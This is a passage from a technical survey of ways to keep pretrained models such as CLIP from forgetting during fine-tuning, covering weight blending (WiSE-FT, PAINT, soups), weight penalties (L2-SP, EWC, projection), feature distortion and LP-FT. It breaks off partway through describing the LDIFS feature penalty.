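Suppose the original model is given a sketch of a lemon and scores "lemon" 6 and "tennis ball" 2. The fine-tuned model, which is less confident on sketches, scores them 3 and 3.5 and gets it wrong. The averages are 4.5 and 2.75, so the blend predicts "lemon". On a photograph, the fine-tuned model would typically have the wider margin and determine the blend's prediction.

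Wortsman and colleagues checked whether real models behave like this. They counted the images that only one model in a pair classified correctly, and found more for the original and fine-tuned heads than for two heads trained on different halves of ImageNet. When the original and fine-tuned models disagreed, the original model's answer prevailed more often on four of the five shifted sets, while the fine-tuned model's did on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, the shifted set most like ImageNet. The average gap between each model's top two scores followed the same pattern, with the original model more decisive under shift and the fine-tuned one more decisive on ImageNet.

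Blending the heads alone improves accuracy under distribution shift. For the larger CLIP model, a head trained on ImageNet reached 85.2% on ImageNet and 72.6% under shift, while the caption head reached 76.6% and 73.4%. Mixing the two equally gave 83.7% and 75.9%.

This argument holds only if the two models' scores are on similar scales. If one model's scores were ten times larger, they would determine the blended prediction whenever the models disagreed, whatever α was. For ALIGN, Wortsman and colleagues rescaled the original model's scores on ImageNet training data before blending.

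When fine-tuning changes the encoder too, the equality becomes an approximation. If the fine-tuned weights are close enough to the original ones, the output f changes roughly in proportion to the change in the weights:

f(θ1) ≈ f(θ0) + ∇f(θ0) · (θ1 − θ0)

The blend moves a fraction α of the same way, so its output is

f(θ0) + α ∇f(θ0) · (θ1 − θ0) ≈ (1−α) f(θ0) + α f(θ1)

which is again the average of the two outputs. Wortsman and colleagues observe some difference between the two methods in practice, so real fine-tuning is not quite this well behaved, but both trace a favourable curve. The output ensemble has to run two networks for every image and the blend runs one.

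Output ensembles are still useful when networks have different architectures and their weights can't be averaged. Wortsman and colleagues combined the original CLIP with an unrelated ImageNet classifier, EfficientNet-B6, which scored 86.5% on ImageNet but only 62.3% under shift. Averaging the two models' scores equally gave 86.2% on ImageNet and 75.9% under shift. CLIP alone gets a little over 73% under shift, so the ensemble beat both models there, which again suggests that the gain comes from the models making different errors.

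### A moving average that starts at the original model

Many training programs keep a running average of the weights, called an exponential moving average. After each training step t, the program updates the average μ:

μ(t) = β μ(t−1) + (1−β) θ(t)

Here β is just below 1. If the average starts at the original weights, μ(0) = θ0, then after T steps θ0 still has a share of βᵀ in it. The remaining share, 1 − βᵀ, is a weighted average of the weights from each training step. The result is a blend with α = 1 − βᵀ, but with that weighted average in place of the final weights θ1.

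Ten passes over ImageNet in batches of 512 take about 25,000 steps. With β = 0.9999, the original model's share at the end is about 8%, so α is 0.92. With β = 0.99999, the share is about 78%, so α is 0.22. With a common setting like β = 0.99, the share is effectively zero.

Wortsman and colleagues varied β and found that the results moved along the same curve of ImageNet accuracy against shifted accuracy as WiSE-FT. Anyone who already keeps a moving average of the weights may therefore be blending without knowing it. But the user has to pick β before the run and gets only one point on the curve, whereas saving the original and fine-tuned weights lets them reach every point afterwards. Blending a moving average with the original model further improved accuracy under shift in some of the paper's tests.

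### An original model with no usable head

CLIP can classify ImageNet images before fine-tuning because its text embeddings of class captions serve as a classification head. Many pretrained models have no such head. If someone adds a randomly initialised head and then fine-tunes, the original model's head is untrained, and every blend of the original and fine-tuned weights includes some of its random weights.

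Sometimes the classification head from pretraining can be reused. The ViT-H/14 above had learned to sort images into about 18,000 categories, and Wortsman and colleagues matched 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories to them by hand.

Otherwise the user can train a head for the original model, so that both models in the blend have one that works. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* for models pretrained on ImageNet without labels. They froze the encoder, trained a head on the downstream data, and saved that model as θ0. They then fine-tuned the whole model from θ0 to get θ1 (a two-stage recipe called LP-FT) and blended θ0 and θ1 equally.

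Their study tested whether methods meant to improve accuracy under distribution shift still help when labelled data are scarce. It used ImageNet, iWildCam (animals photographed by camera traps, with new cameras at test time) and Camelyon (tissue slides that may contain a tumour, with a new hospital at test time). The small training subsets contained about 1,000 to 30,000 images.

Subtracting the LP-FT result from the blend's shows how much blending contributed. For a model called MSN on ImageNet, blending added 2.2 to 2.9 points of accuracy on shifted data with the small subsets and lost 0.3 with the full training set. On iWildCam, the effect ranged from −2.6 to +1.3 points with small subsets and was −5.7 with all the data. On Camelyon, blending added about five points with all the data and changed accuracy by a point or less with the small subsets. The workaround makes blending possible,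 but the benefit is much less dependable than with CLIP.

CLIP with its own caption head did better in the same study. On iWildCam with the full training set, the blend reached 44.9% on new cameras, compared with 33.9% for CLIP fine-tuned with LP-FT. With small subsets, it led by three to eight points. Some of that lead may come from starting with the caption head, which LP-FT replaces with a random one, rather than from averaging the weights.

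Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning for Pre-trained 3D Point Cloud Models*, worked with models that recognise objects from clouds of points in space. They fine-tuned with a new head, blended only the encoder, froze the blended encoder and then trained the head again. With a model called ReCon, fine-tuning alone gave 93.80% accuracy on scanned objects without background. Blending the encoder while keeping the head from fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 87.78%, and retraining the head on the same blended encoder raised it to 92.60%.

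If downstream accuracy falls steeply as α drops below 1, the features may have become worse, or the head may no longer fit them. Retraining the head takes little time and distinguishes between the two.

### A dip along the path

The path between the original and fine-tuned weights is clearly broken if some blend along it scores below both models. A plot of accuracy against α then dips in the middle instead of curving upward. Detecting this requires scores for at least the original model, the fine-tuned model and one blend.

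Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ReCon on scanned objects with the background removed. They then measured retained knowledge with a linear classifier on the encoder's features for ModelNet40, a set of computer-drawn objects not used in fine-tuning. The original encoder scored 92.34% and the fine-tuned one 91.00%, but the blend at α = 0.5 scored only 83.83%. Blends from α = 0.2 to 0.7 all scored unusually low. When they fine-tuned ReCon on a harder version of the same scanned objects, the blend at α = 0.5 scored 92.75%, higher than both the original and fine-tuned encoders. They suggest that pretraining and the no-background task pulled the weights in conflicting directions, but they did not test this.

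There is little evidence that long or aggressive fine-tuning causes such dips, even though it moves the weights further. The ViT-B/16 run in the table was aggressive enough to lose over four points under shift, yet its blends were excellent.

The best support comes from DINO, one of the models in the study by Singh and colleagues. With small subsets of ImageNet, blending gave DINO slightly higher accuracy on the shifted sets than LP-FT did. After twenty passes over the full million images, LP-FT scored about 47% on the shifted sets and the blend about 29%. The study's effective robustness figures imply that the blend's accuracy on ImageNet itself was about 56%, compared with 81% for LP-FT. The original weights should also have scored well above 56%, because heads trained on 13 or fewer images per class already averaged nearly 57% with the same encoder.

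That would be a severe dip after a long run. But MSN had the same long run and lost almost nothing by blending, and some figures in the study's tables contradict each other, so the dip may be a misprint. A long run therefore gives more reason to check the path, but isn't enough to tell whether the path is sound.

### An original model that knows too little

If the original model is no use on the downstream task, mixing it in can only hurt there. Singh and colleagues found this with CLIP on Camelyon:

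| α | Same hospitals, full data | New hospital, full data | New hospital, small subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.48 | 51.55 | 51.55 |
| 0.5 | 75.68 | 70.60 | 59.98 |
| 1 | 99.47 | 94.27 | 87.71 |

With two classes, 50% is chance, so the original CLIP could not tell tumours from healthy tissue by matching images to captions. Blending in its weights at α = 0.5 lowered accuracy at the new hospital by nearly 24 points. Singh and colleagues therefore used α = 1, which is fine-tuning without blending.

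This matters for reading their main conclusion. They report that WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method to improve robustness significantly across all three datasets and across amounts of data. On Camelyon, the method that earned this result involved no blending. (They tried only 0, 0.5 and 1, so a value such as 0.9 might have been better still.)

Blending can still help when the original model's accuracy is low, however. On iWildCam, the original CLIP scored 15.5 on a measure that balances rare and common species, and the fine-tuned model scored 39.9 on new cameras. Wortsman and colleagues got 46.1 by blending the two equally. With 182 species to choose from, a score of 15 is far above guessing, so the original model had learned something useful for the task. In a test on satellite images from around the world, the original model had 23.8% accuracy in its worst region, but blending it in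 still raised the fine-tuned model from 46.0% to 49.5%. It is therefore worth comparing the original model with chance before blending, and a quick sweep of blending ratios will show whether blending helps.

An original model that is weak on the target task can still know a great deal about other things. On Camelyon, α = 1 is the right choice for someone who only wants a tumour detector. But anyone who also wants to use the same CLIP model for other tasks needs it to keep that other knowledge, which accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital doesn't measure.

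### Judging a blend by other tasks

All the shifted sets above keep the downstream task the same. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) uses the same averaging to address forgetting of other tasks. Its method, PAINT, differs from WiSE-FT in which weights fine-tuning may change and in how the user picks α.

PAINT keeps the caption head frozen and trains only the image encoder. This barely reduces downstream accuracy on the three datasets tested. The finished model still accepts any list of captions, whereas a WiSE-FT model's head covers only the categories it was fine-tuned on.

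They choose the α that gives the highest average of two validation accuracies, one on the new task and one on a "supported task", which is a task the model already does well, usually ImageNet. This rule would accept a ten-point loss on ImageNet for an eleven-point gain on the new task, so it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its accuracy on the supported task.

Ilharco and colleagues ran PAINT separately on nine tasks where CLIP ViT-L/14's zero-shot accuracy is poor, including classifying satellite photographs, traffic signs, textures and house numbers. Accuracy on the new task rose by 15 to 60 percentage points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. Replacing ImageNet with one of four other supported tasks gave similar results and similar values of α.

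Retained knowledge here means zero-shot accuracy on things CLIP was already good at, such as everyday objects and food. A loss in a specialised area would not appear in these scores.

Mukhoti and colleagues found that fine-tuning the small CLIP model on EuroSAT lowered its zero-shot accuracy on RESISC45, the other set of overhead images, by 28 points. When Ilharco and colleagues ran PAINT on EuroSAT, accuracy on RESISC45 fell by only 1.3 points, from 71.0% to 69.7%. The difference is large, but blending can't account for all of it, because Ilharco and colleagues also used a much larger model and a gentler fine-tuning recipe.

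In seven other pairings of related tasks, learning one task improved performance on the other by 1.1 to 19.2 points. The benefit can also extend to categories absent from the fine-tuning data. When Ilharco and colleagues trained on half of EuroSAT's ten categories, accuracy on the other half rose from 79.9% to 87.2%. They also trained CLIP to count objects in pictures containing 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 of them. Accuracy on pictures with 3, 7 or 10 objects rose from 59% to over 99%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than half a point.

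PAINT also reduced a known weakness in CLIP, which will call a cat a dog if someone sticks a note reading "dog" beside it. Training CLIP on pictures with misleading words added by a program, then blending the weights, raised accuracy by 41 points on 110 real photographs of objects with notes on them.

PAINT works better on larger models. Ilharco and colleagues compared the best single blend with the best possible result on each task separately, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Fine-tuning also changed the weights and features less in larger models, which is consistent with the idea that a large network can learn something new with smaller changes. ResNets, an older network design, lost more accuracy than vision transformers of similar size. The trade-off between old and new tasks will therefore probably be worse for a small model or a ResNet than in the headline results.

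### Averaging several fine-tuned models

Nothing limits the average to two models. If a user has fine-tuned one original model separately on k tasks, the blend becomes

θ = (1−α)θ0 + α × (θ1 + θ2 + … + θk) / k

Ilharco and colleagues averaged the specialist models for all nine tasks. The result improved on the original model but did worse than fine-tuning once on the nine datasets combined and then blending. This may be partly because averaging scales each specialist's changes down to at most one ninth of their size. Searching for a separate mixing weight for each model helped by only 0.3 to 0.4 points on average. Combining the data produced a single ViT-L/14 that came within half a point of using a separate specialist for each task. Averaging is mainly useful when nobody can combine the datasets.

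A model soup averages the weights of several models fine-tuned on the same task with different settings, such as learning rates and numbers of training passes. Singh and colleagues made soups from nine models using a greedy method, which adds a model to the average only if this improves downstream validation accuracy.

Soups did not protect CLIP's existing ability. The original CLIP scored 57.4% on the shifted sets without any fine-tuning. With one training image per ImageNet category, WiSE-FT scored about 58% and the soup about 24%. With roughly 13 images per category, the soup was still ten points below the original model. The soup's ingredients started from a newly trained head, while WiSE-FT started from a head built from captions, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Even so, a standard soup does not include θ0, and the greedy rule selects models only by their performance on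 the downstream task. A user who wants the benefits of both methods can make the soup first, then use it as θ1 in an ordinary blend with the original model.

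## Penalising movement of the weights

Weight blending undoes part of the change after unconstrained fine-tuning, whereas a weight penalty limits the change during training. Both pull the model toward the pretrained weights θ0, and each has a single parameter that controls how strongly. In a simplified setting, basic algebra shows which method keeps more of the old knowledge.

### L2-SP

The simplest weight penalty is L2-SP, where "L2" refers to squared distance and "SP" to the starting point. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommend it as the standard baseline for fine-tuning:

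loss = task loss + (λ/2) Σ (θᵢ − θ0ᵢ)²

The sum runs over every weight that the original model had. A new output head has no useful starting point, so Li and colleagues give it a separate penalty that pulls its weights toward zero.

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its starting value with a strength of λ times the distance it has moved. If a weight started at 0.20 and is now 0.26, the pull is 0.06λ toward 0.20.

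With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of η, one training step is

θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ + ηλ θ0 − η × (gradient of the task loss)

The first two terms are a weight blend, so every step mixes in a small share, ηλ, of the original model. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) show in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* that each new step multiplies the contribution of all earlier gradients by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 0.001, a gradient from 1,000 steps ago keeps about 37% of its original contribution, and one from 5,000 steps ago keeps less than 1%. A change to the weights therefore lasts only if later gradients keep renewing it. Blending at the end of training, by contrast, multiplies the contribution of every step by the same α.

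Most fine-tuning uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. A penalty inside the loss goes through the same division, so its pull is weakest on the weights with the largest gradients. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, write the penalty as a separate operation after the Adam step:

```
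for each training step:
    theta = adam_step(theta, task_gradient)
    theta = theta - eta * lam * (theta - theta_0)
```

This is not exactly the same as minimising the loss above, but it pulls every weight back by the same fraction of its movement.

### Decay toward zero

Ordinary weight decay looks almost the same:

loss = task loss + (λ/2) Σ θᵢ²

Weight decay is a common way to limit overfitting when training a network from scratch, and many fine-tuning recipes keep it. But it pulls weights toward zero, which has no special significance for a pretrained model. A weight still at its pretrained value of 0.20 is pulled toward zero with strength 0.20λ, where λ is the decay coefficient.

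If the downstream task doesn't use a weight, no gradient opposes weight decay, which multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ at every step. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate η of 10⁻⁵, 10,000 steps remove about 1% of the weight. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, they remove 63%. Weight decay can therefore damage pretrained knowledge stored in weights that the new task doesn't use.

Li and colleagues compared the two penalties on image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet or on Places 365, a dataset of scenes. After fine-tuning each classifier on a smaller dataset, they restored its original output head and tested it on its original task without retraining.

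| Downstream dataset | Original task | Change with decay toward zero | Change with L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | Places 365 | −24.1 | −5.3 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | ImageNet | −14.1 | −4.7 |
| Caltech 256 (30 images per class) | ImageNet | −15.4 | −4.2 |
| Caltech 256 (60 images per class) | ImageNet | −16.9 | −3.6 |

L2-SP also gave higher downstream accuracy in all four cases, by 1.1 to 4.6 points, so the models did not retain more pretrained knowledge merely by learning less of the new task. This gain depends on the downstream task, because staying near the original weights helps only if they are a good starting point for it. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) likewise found L2-SP better than weight decay on Caltech, but worse on datasets chosen for being unlike ImageNet.

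The table has no run without a penalty, so it can't show how much of the forgetting came from decay and how much from fine-tuning itself. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested decay separately. They trained small networks that each draw one picture by turning pixel coordinates into colours. They then repeatedly fine-tuned a network on one region of a butterfly picture, gradually turning the butterfly into a fly and back, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. Adding decay to the fine-tuning increased the damage. At strengths of 10⁻⁴ and above, the networks couldn't learn the changes at all.

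Lehman and Stanley think this probably happens because the fine-tuning loss covers only part of the image, so the easiest way to shrink the weights is to spoil the rest. Their test used one image and networks of about 29,000 weights, which is far from CLIP, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the explanation would apply to any model whose fine-tuning data cover only part of what it learned in pretraining.

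Decay toward zero makes sense with LoRA, a popular way of fine-tuning large models with fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices, whose product it adds to them. When that product is zero, the model is identical to the original. Tian and colleagues (2024) point out that shrinking the added matrices therefore pulls the model toward its starting point, much as L2-SP does. The same weight decay setting can thus protect pretrained knowledge in LoRA but erode it in full fine-tuning.

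### When a penalty keeps more than a blend

L2-SP and weight blending both end up somewhere between θ0 and θ1, but usually not at the same point. To see the difference, suppose that the downstream loss is a simple bowl with its lowest point at the fine-tuned weights:

downstream loss = ½ Σ hᵢ (θᵢ − θ1ᵢ)²

Here hᵢ is the curvature in direction i, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the model moves away from θ1 in that direction. Add the L2-SP penalty, and the total is lowest where its slope is zero:

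hᵢ (θᵢ − θ1ᵢ) + λ (θᵢ − θ0ᵢ) = 0

Solving for θᵢ gives

θᵢ = θ0ᵢ + [hᵢ / (hᵢ + λ)] × (θ1ᵢ − θ0ᵢ)

With the penalty, the weights move a fraction hᵢ / (hᵢ + λ) of the way to their fine-tuned value along each direction i. They move nearly all the way along directions that matter a lot to the downstream task and stay close to their original values along directions that hardly matter. Blending moves them by the same fraction, α, along every direction.

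For example, suppose θ0 and θ1 differ by 1 in each of two directions, and the downstream task depends strongly on the first (h = 10) and weakly on the second (h = 0.1). With λ = 1, the penalty lets the weights move 0.91 of the way from θ0 to θ1 in the first direction but only 0.09 in the second. A blend with α = 0.9 moves them 0.9 of the way in both.

How much the model forgets depends on which directions matter most for the old knowledge. Suppose that the old loss is also a bowl, with its lowest point at θ0. The table gives two versions of this loss. In version A, its curvature is (1, 10), so the old knowledge depends mostly on the direction that hardly affects the downstream loss. In version B, its curvature is (10, 0.1), the same as that of the downstream loss.

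| Method | Downstream loss | Old loss, version A | Old loss, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0 | 5.50 | 5.05 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.083 | 0.45 | 4.13 |
| Blend, α = 0.9 | 0.051 | 4.46 | 4.09 |
| Blend, α = 0.872 | 0.083 | 4.18 | 3.84 |

In version A, the penalty keeps far more of the old knowledge. The blend moves the weights 0.9 of the way along the second direction, which greatly harms the old knowledge and brings almost no downstream benefit. In version B, the blend with α = 0.9 is slightly better both at keeping old knowledge and on the downstream task. Lowering α to 0.872 makes the downstream losses equal and slightly increases the blend's advantage in keeping old knowledge in version B.

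Neither method is better in general, then. The winner depends on where the old knowledge lies. A penalty can take this into account by giving each direction its own importance, Fᵢ:

penalty = (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ0ᵢ)²

The same algebra gives a movement of hᵢ / (hᵢ + λFᵢ). If every Fᵢ is 1, this is L2-SP. If Fᵢ equals the downstream curvature hᵢ, every direction moves by 1 / (1 + λ), which is a weight blend. If Fᵢ equals the curvature of the old loss, no other weights could lower one of the two losses without raising the other. In version A, correct importances would give an old loss of 0.42, compared with 0.45 for L2-SP at the same downstream loss.

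Blending is therefore ideal when the old and new tasks depend on the same directions in the same proportions. That seems more likely for a distribution shift, where the task stays the same, than for an unrelated task such as reading traffic signs after training on satellite photographs. This may partly explain why blending does so well on sketches and renditions, though the algebra alone isn't enough to show it.

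Stopping early has a similar effect to the penalty. In the same example, ten steps of plain gradient descent with no penalty, at a learning rate of 0.1, move the weights all the way along the first direction and 0.10 of the way along the second. The downstream loss is then 0.041 and the old loss in version A is 0.55. A fair test of L2-SP therefore needs a baseline with a well-chosen training length.

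### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to estimate how much each weight matters to the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered most.

The stiffness Fᵢ is a quantity called the Fisher information, which takes four steps to estimate:

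1. Run the original model on examples of the old task.
2. For each example, draw an answer from the model's own predicted probabilities.
3. Compute how fast the log-probability of that answer changes as weight i changes.
4. Square the result and average it over the examples.

A weight's Fisher value is large if a small change in that weight would alter the predictions a lot. Near the lowest point of the old loss, this value matches the loss's curvature, which is the measure of importance derived above. To keep the calculation manageable, EWC uses one value per weight and ignores how changes to two weights can reinforce or cancel each other.

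Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same new order. Plain training on the second task ruined performance on the first. An equal penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly, while EWC did well on both tasks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked the importance estimates by adding random noise to the weights of networks that played Atari games. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were informative. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the estimates, did as much harm as noise concentrated on the low-Fisher weights. They conclude that EWC overstates the certainty that some weights are unimportant.

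Lubana and colleagues found two further weaknesses in EWC. Each step mixes a share ηλFᵢ of the original model into weight i, and if this share exceeds 1, the update overshoots the original value. Fisher values vary enormously between weights, so the share can exceed 1 for a few weights while staying far below 1 for the rest. In one small image network, training became unstable when the share exceeded 1 for only 5 of 1.2 million weights. The largest Fisher value therefore limits λ for the whole network, which leaves weights with small Fisher values almost unprotected.

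Those weakly protected weights tend to be in the deeper layers, nearer the output. Lubana and colleagues cite earlier work that found most forgetting there. They trained networks on ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes in turn, with one pass over each. Accuracy on earlier groups fell by an average of 9.1 points with plain fine-tuning, 2.1 with EWC and 0.2 with an equal penalty on every weight. The equal penalty also gave slightly higher average accuracy than EWC.

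An equal penalty prevented learning in the digit experiment but not here, probably because the tasks were different. Shuffling the pixels makes the old early features nearly useless, so the network has to change a great deal. New groups of everyday photographs can reuse most of the old features, and each group had its own output head. An equal penalty is probably good enough when the new task needs only modest changes.

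Li and colleagues found that adding Fisher values to L2-SP reduced the loss of accuracy on the original task by a further 0.4 to 0.6 points, with downstream accuracy about the same or slightly lower. They recommend L2-SP alone for users who care only about the downstream task.

EWC also needs examples of the old task, but only once, before fine-tuning. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 were enough for a stable estimate on its CIFAR-10 models. For a model like CLIP, whose training data are not public, a user would have to choose substitute images, and the penalty would then protect the weights that matter most for those images.

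### Where the quadratic picture stops holding

The bowl-shaped losses explain the difference between the methods well, but they leave out several things that happen in real networks.

In the example, the old loss is lowest at θ0, so any movement increases it. Blends of real models can beat the original model on data it was already good at, as the best blends of CLIP did under distribution shift. Because some movement away from θ0 helped there, a penalty on all movement would lose part of the improvement.

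The curvature also changes as the weights move, so Fisher values measured at θ0 describe the loss only near θ0. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives an exact expression for the rise in loss on the old task for classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss. If the model has fully learned the old task, this rise equals the average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) between its old and new predictions. A quadratic penalty approximates this only for small changes.

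Over longer distances, θ0 and θ1 may not lie in the same bowl of the loss surface. *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning* (Tian, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case with a CLIP ResNet-50 fine-tuned on photographs of everyday objects. Blending it with the original model drastically reduced accuracy, yet L2-SP raised mean accuracy on sketches, paintings and other styles from 34.2% to 38.3%. L2-SP didn't need a good straight path between θ0 and θ1, because after each small pull toward θ0, the next gradient step could correct any harm to the downstream task. A blend made after training gets no such correction.

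### Capping the distance

Projection methods replace the steady pull with a hard limit. The user chooses a radius γ, and the weights can move freely inside it. If a training step takes them further from θ0 than γ, the program moves them straight back to the boundary:

θ ← θ0 + (γ / ‖θ − θ0‖) × (θ − θ0)

This is a weight blend with α = γ / ‖θ − θ0‖. Most versions apply it to each layer separately, so each layer can have its own α.

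The radii are hard to choose. A vision transformer like the ones above has 154 groups of weights, and testing every combination of even two radii per group would take more than 10⁴⁵ runs. The 2023 method, called TPGM, learns the radii by gradient descent on validation data while holding the network's weights fixed. The learned radii were generally small for the early layers and larger for the later ones, which suggests that the early features needed less change.

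On CLIP ViT-B, TPGM applied the limit only once, after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, which made it in effect a blend with a different α for each group of weights. Accuracy averaged over ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 stayed level with ordinary fine-tuning, and mean accuracy on three shifted sets rose from 40.6% to 48.6%. A stricter version scored 51.4% on the shifted sets, while an ordinary blend with slightly lower ImageNet accuracy scored 50.7%. Learning the radii therefore improved only slightly on a well-chosen single α.

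The 2024 paper by Tian and colleagues describes a way to treat layers differently with less computation. At each step, the method pulls a layer back toward its original weights only if the direction that lowers the task loss also points toward them, a sign that the layer's movement has stopped helping.

### Whether weight distance measures the right thing

The main objection to all these methods is that the distance a model's weights have moved is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed, which is what users care about. In the two-unit network that computes the absolute value of x, changing the weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) gives a squared distance of 8 but leaves every output the same. Changing them to (0, 0) gives a squared distance of only 2 but makes every output zero.

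Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for measurements that predict forgetting. They trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it in various ways to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. The total size of the weight changes accounted for 34% of the variation in forgetting, and squared distance weighted by Fisher values accounted for 58%. Changes in internal activations accounted for 52% to 55%, while the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on the new task accounted for 96%. This result supports comparing outputs over comparing features.

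The advantage of KL divergence shrinks on language models, where Shenfeld and colleagues report that it explains 71% of the variation in forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each comparison included only six models.

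Penalising a measurement can also be useful even if it predicts forgetting poorly. Those studies compared models trained in very different ways, and some of the models may have moved a long way in harmless directions. A penalty restricts harmless and harmful movements alike, so it limits learning more than necessary, but it can still prevent damage, as it did in Li and colleagues' comparison with weight decay.

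L2-SP needs no old data and no second forward pass through the original model. Li and colleagues put the extra arithmetic at less than 1% of a training step for a ResNet-101. The main overhead is memory for a copy of θ0, which takes 14 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights stored at two bytes each. EWC must also store one Fisher value per weight.

Another advantage of a weight penalty is that it doesn't depend on choosing the right inputs. If the weights barely move, the outputs barely change on any input, including untested ones. A penalty on features or outputs lets the weights move further, but it measures the effect only on the examples the user supplies.

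## Penalising movement of the features

Understanding how ordinary fine-tuning moves features makes it easier to judge what a feature penalty must prevent. The clearest account of this movement comes from a model small enough to solve by hand.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network with two linear layers. An encoder matrix B turns an input x into features Bx, and a head v turns the features into a prediction, v · Bx. The encoder starts from pretrained values, but the head is new, so it starts at zero or at random.

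With squared error, each training example changes B in proportion to

(target − prediction) × v × xᵀ

Every step therefore adds multiples of the training inputs to the rows of B. If a direction in the input space is at right angles to all the training inputs, its features never change. But all inputs share the head, which ends up fitted to the altered features and then has to work with the unaltered ones too. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

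Suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the pretrained encoder computes a single feature, x₁ + x₂. A head of 2 then gives the right answer for every input. Suppose also that x₂ = 0 in all the training data. A linear probe keeps the encoder fixed and finds the head of 2. Fine-tuning from a head of zero changes both the head and the encoder's weight on x₁. With very small steps, their squares grow by equal amounts, so training stops when the head is 1.25 and the weight on x₁ is 1.60. Their product is 2, so the training error is zero. But the weight on x₂ is still 1, so for the input (0, 1) the model predicts 1.25 instead of 2.

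Stopping early would make this worse, because the head climbs steadily from 0 to 1.25, so stopping sooner leaves it further from 2. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that when the pretrained features are good enough and the test inputs include directions missing from the training data, the error of fine-tuning stays above a positive bound throughout training.

They then compared fine-tuning with linear probes on real networks. Fine-tuning had a higher average accuracy on ordinary test data, at 85.1% against 82.9%, but a lower one over ten shifted test sets, at 59.3% against 66.2%. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, whose makers had tried to reproduce the original datasets closely. The gap narrowed only slightly when they chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted data, which a user could not normally do.

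As predicted, fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images less than those of ordinary test images, but the difference was smaller than in the linear model. In one animal classification task, the training set had some kinds of bear and the shifted set had others. The features moved by an average of 0.0188 for ordinary test images and 0.0167 for shifted images. The linear model would predict no movement for a completely new direction. Photographs of different kinds of bear share most of their visual content, so a change made for one kind mostly carries over to another.

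### Training the head first

In the toy example, a head that starts at 2 gives no training error, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the model is right everywhere. LP-FT, described in the section on blending, is based on this idea. It trains a head on the frozen encoder before fine-tuning the whole network.

In tests by Kumar and colleagues, LP-FT averaged 85.7% on ordinary data and 68.9% on shifted data, beating both fine-tuning and linear probes. On the animal task, it moved the features less than a tenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. The proof that LP-FT avoids distortion covers only perfect pretrained features, so the evidence for real models comes from these experiments.

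Starting from CLIP's caption head probably gives some of the same protection. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a new head, and its accuracy on renditions fell to 52.4%. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the same architecture from a caption head and got 65.6% on renditions, with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. Their recipes also differed in other ways, so the head may not explain the whole gap.

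Starting from a good head helps preserve knowledge of other tasks, but often isn't enough. Mukhoti and colleagues compared caption heads with heads from a linear probe (LP-FT). After fine-tuning on traffic signs, linear-probe accuracy on other tasks fell by an average of 5.90 points with the caption head and only 0.94 with LP-FT. After fine-tuning on house numbers, it fell by 11.12 and 8.73 points. House numbers are a hard case because the original features are poor for them. But accuracy on other tasks also fell by 6.02 points with LP-FT on handwritten digits, where the linear probe was already 98.65% accurate. This is probably because classification loss keeps falling as a model becomes more confident in answers it already gets right, so the encoder keeps changing after there is little left to learn.

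A feature penalty opposes that movement directly. In the toy example, it would add λ times the squared change in the feature on the training inputs. The total loss is then zero only when the weight on x₁ is 1 and the head is 2. Training reaches that point for any positive λ, even from a head of zero. (L2-SP on the encoder would do the same here, because the encoder has only one layer and its weights determine the feature directly.)

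### LDIFS

The LDIFS penalty of Mukhoti and colleagues needs a frozen copy of the original image encoder. At each training step, the program does the following:

1. Run the same batch of downstream images through the original encoder and the one being trained.
2. Take the activations from five evenly spaced points in each encoder.
3. Flatten each layer's activations into one long vector and divide it by its length.
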